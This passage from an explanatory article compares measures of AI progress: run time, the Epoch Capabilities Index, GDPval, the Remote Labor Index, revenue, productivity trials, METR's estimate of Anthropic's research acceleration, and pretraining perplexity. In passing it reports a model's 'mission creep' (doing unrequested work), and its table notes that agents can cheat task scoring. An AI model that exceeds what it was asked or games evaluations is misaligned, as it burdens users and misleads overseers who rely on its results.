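Run time is even harder to interpret when many agents work at once. The Bun port took 11 days and used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, so their combined run time was at most 704 days, or nearly two years. A company could accurately describe the project as lasting 11 days or as involving many months of agent work. Measuring the port by how long it would have taken people avoids this problem, because that time doesn't depend on how many agents did the work.

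A long run also doesn't show that an agent can do many kinds of work. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic observed among its business customers, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Sequoia's definition requires an agent to figure things out, but Sequoia doesn't specify in how many fields. In the Bun port, Sumner also did some of the figuring out himself, choosing the overall approach and working out how to stop the agents from undoing one another's work.

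Finally, an agent can work for a long time on something nobody requested. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review of a newer OpenAI model, Zvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, so "mission creep" is common. His judgement rests on early reactions rather than measurement. Testers could measure the problem by asking the people who set each task whether the result was what they wanted, and by counting the changes they had not requested. If longer runs produced more of these changes, letting the agent work alone for longer would also mean more work for whoever checks it.

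## Measures of breadth, economic output and research speed

Task horizon and run time measure an agent's work on one job at a time, usually in software. Researchers also track AI progress by combining many benchmarks into one score, by comparing AI's work with what professionals sell, and by estimating how fast AI companies are improving their models.

### One scale for 41 benchmarks

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI points out, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI therefore combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can compare two models even if they never took the same test. In simplified form, the method fits a curve like METR's to each benchmark:

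expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- a is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, as in METR's formula.

A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scored 73% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2. A third model scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, the third model is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 5 points below the hard one's, so the two benchmarks are 15 points apart. The old model is level with the easy benchmark and the new model is 5 points above the hard one, so the new model is 20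 points above the old one.

In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, then the highest of any model. GPT-4 had scored about 126. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 80% horizon would double every 4.3 months under the rule of thumb that Naam used, in which each five-point gain doubles the horizon. That is close to METR's doubling time, but the rule comes from METR's data, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

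The points have no natural meaning. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, at 150. If it had chosen 0 and 100 instead, Astra would have 185 and GPT-4 about −20, so it makes no sense to say that Astra, at 167, is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Comparing two growth rates makes more sense, because their ratio is the same on either scale, but this still assumes that a point represents the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on individual benchmarks.

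A single ECI score, like the ten-domain total, can hide uneven capabilities. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included, and Epoch AI planned to let users recalculate the index with a subset they choose.

### Two tests of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with professionals on work that people are paid to do, but their results differ greatly. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, and the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month later.

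For GDPval, experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task comes with the files needed to do it and a human's finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's product with the human's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans, games and data analysis. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects that pass.

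GPT-5 won or tied about 40% of its comparisons on GDPval but passed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. When the tests were released, the top scores were just under 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% on GDPval for GPT-5.4, though it gave no GDPval result when it launched Astra. The Remote Labor Index scores date from October 2025, so they are useful for comparing the two tests but not for judging current models.

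Task length explains only part of the difference. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and the freelance projects take about 29. Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, going from seven hours to 29 would lower a 40% success rate to about 14%. That is still eight times GPT-5's actual result on the freelance projects.

Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the kind of work and the standard for passing. Many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, while GDPval has more of the documents that language models produce well. A freelance project can also fail because of a single part. An agent that gets each part right 90% of the time would deliver only 12% of 20-part projects without a fault. On GDPval, a flawed report can still win if the human's report is worse.

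Neither score measures the share of jobs that AI could take over. The GDPval tasks arrive with clear instructions and all the necessary files, whereas professionals spend part of their time finding out what a client wants. A high win rate can also hide rare but expensive mistakes. The Remote Labor Index's main weakness at its release was that all the scores were close to zero. The gap between 2.5% and 1.7% amounted to two projects, too few to rank the systems with any confidence.

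### Revenue, adoption and productivity

Customer spending is harder to dismiss than a test score. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at a rate of about eightfold a year.

This apparent acceleration could happen without any company growing faster than before. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $100 million in revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total. To find out whether AI itself is becoming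 useful more quickly, one would have to see whether Anthropic keeps up its growth rate once it is the larger company.

Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company can get. Todd thinks prices are more likely to understate the value of AI than to overstate it, because open-source models force companies to charge less. If a model became much better while its price fell, revenue would reflect little of the improvement.

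Adoption is easier to count but harder to interpret. In a survey that asks firms whether they use AI, a law firm where one partner uses it to summarise emails counts the same as one where agents draft every contract, so the adoption rate would not change if the first firm became like the second. Adoption can also rise for years after a technology stops improving, as more firms start using what it could already do.

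Productivity is closer to what economists want to know, and randomised trials can measure it directly. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to do some of their tasks with AI and some without, and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a follow-up with later tools (METR, 2026), developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

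Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by late 2025 because its sample had become biased. Developers who expect to gain most from AI have the strongest reason to stay out of a trial that sometimes forbids it, and participants may hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI. Recruiting a comparison group gets harder as the tools improve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

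AI companies are a special case, because an AI that makes their researchers more productive also speeds up the development of better AI. METR staff spent August 12 to October 29, 2026 at Anthropic estimating the size of this effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

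The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

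Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure is lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

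METR says it might be overestimating the acceleration because AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam similarly argues that much of the acceleration visible in public models was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. For example, a company whose yearly gain rises from 8 points to 15 has sped up 1.9 times, but it is barely outpacing a frontier that gains 14 points a year. METR might also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

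Readers can check little of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

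METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

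### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's very uncertain guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI still mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own.

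The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't mean the company gains as much.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that a twelvefold gain for researchers could be compatible with a doubling of the company's overall progress. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, and she estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double it. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square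 of the speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten times because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner.

Kwa (2026) instead uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, eight times as much code does only four times as much. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

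The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano propose a rival explanation. As Naam summarises it, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, and their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on compute for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, develops that possibility with a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

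software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research and development. Doubling the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour if C stayed the same, but only twice as much if C also doubled. In the second case, the extra compute would account for 45% of the gain. Applying that split to METR's 80% would reduce AI's share to 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half.

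The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. Tadepalli expects a company to buy more compute for experiments because AI gives its researchers more ideas to test. If Anthropic bought more compute for that reason, AI also caused the purchase, and METR's higher share is defensible. But, as Tadepalli concludes, the lower share is more useful to a government that wants to slow progress, because governments can restrict compute more easily than researchers' use of AI.

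The cause also matters under Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra explains that to meet the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from compute or other inputs. METR's figures suggest that Anthropic has met the first condition or is close to it. Whether it has met the second depends on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

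### Perplexity as a measure of pace

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no tasks, judges or human baseline. Zvi reports that the company published how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, called on other developers to do the same, and suggested using the figure to track the pace of AI progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

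perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The inverses of these probabilities, 2, 4, 8 and 4, multiply to 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, which is the perplexity. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

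Perplexity has advantages for tracking the pace of AI progress. Developers already calculate something equivalent during training, and it changes smoothly, so a slowdown or an acceleration would show up without the need for harder tests. Companies that had agreed to slow down could compare their curves.

But two companies' perplexity figures are comparable only if they use the same text and split it into tokens in the same way. If another model split the text above into eight tokens instead of four and gave the whole passage the same probability, its perplexity would be 2, although it predicted the text no better. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove this problem. Using new, private text would prevent a model from scoring well by memorising the passage.

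Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning and a better harness can turn a model that predicts text into an agent that completes projects, without lowering the original model's perplexity. A company could hold its pretraining steady, report no progress on this measure and still release much more capable agents. Even when perplexity does fall, the drop doesn't show which jobs the model has become able to do.

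### How the measures compare

In the table, "reliability" means whether a measure captures how consistently a system succeeds, and "new skills" means whether it captures learning that lasts.

| Measure | Unit | Who measures | Breadth | Reliability | New skills | Ceiling | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Skilled-human working time | METR | Mostly software | Partly, at 80% | No | About 16 hours before METR's new suite | Moderate, since agents can cheat the scoring |
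| Unattended run time | Clock time | Mostly AI companies | Any job given to an agent | No | No | None | Easy, since slow agents run longer |
| ECI | Points on a chosen scale | Epoch AI | 41 benchmarks | Little | No | Rises with harder benchmarks | Moderate, since training must target many tests |
| GDPval | Share of comparisons won or tied | OpenAI | 44 occupations | Little | No | 100% | Moderate, since polish may sway judges |
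| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects accepted | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Freelance computer work | Partly, since whole projects must pass | No | 100% | Fairly hard |
| Revenue | Money | AI companies | Anything customers buy | Indirectly | Indirectly | None | Moderate, through pricing and accounting |
| Research speed | Multiple of an earlier pace | METR, with Anthropic's data | AI research at one company | Indirectly | Indirectly | None | Moderate, since the company supplies the data |
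| Pretraining perplexity | Equally likely choices per token | AI companies | Whatever the text covers | No | No | Cannot fall below the text's own unpredictability | Easy without shared text |

The ECI comes closest to the cognitive definitions of AGI because it covers many kinds of mental task. But it only compares models with one another, so no score corresponds to human level. Predicting varied text requires varied knowledge, so perplexity is also related to these definitions, though more loosely.

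GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and revenue approximate the economic definitions of AGI. Within software, task horizon does too, because it is measured in human working time, which has a price. Run time relates only to the Charter's autonomy requirement. Research speed concerns the economic value of AI in one line of work, but that work affects how soon the other measures rise. None of these measures covers physical work such as nursing or building, except that revenue would include any robot sales.

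No measure in the table approximates the learning-based definitions. Revenue might rise if customers paid more for an assistant that learned their business, and research might speed up if agents learned from each experiment, but neither figure would show that learning was the cause. In all the tests, the system starts each task afresh. To measure lasting learning, a tester would have to teach a system something new, record how much practice it needed, give it other work for several weeks, and then check whether it could still do what it had learned.
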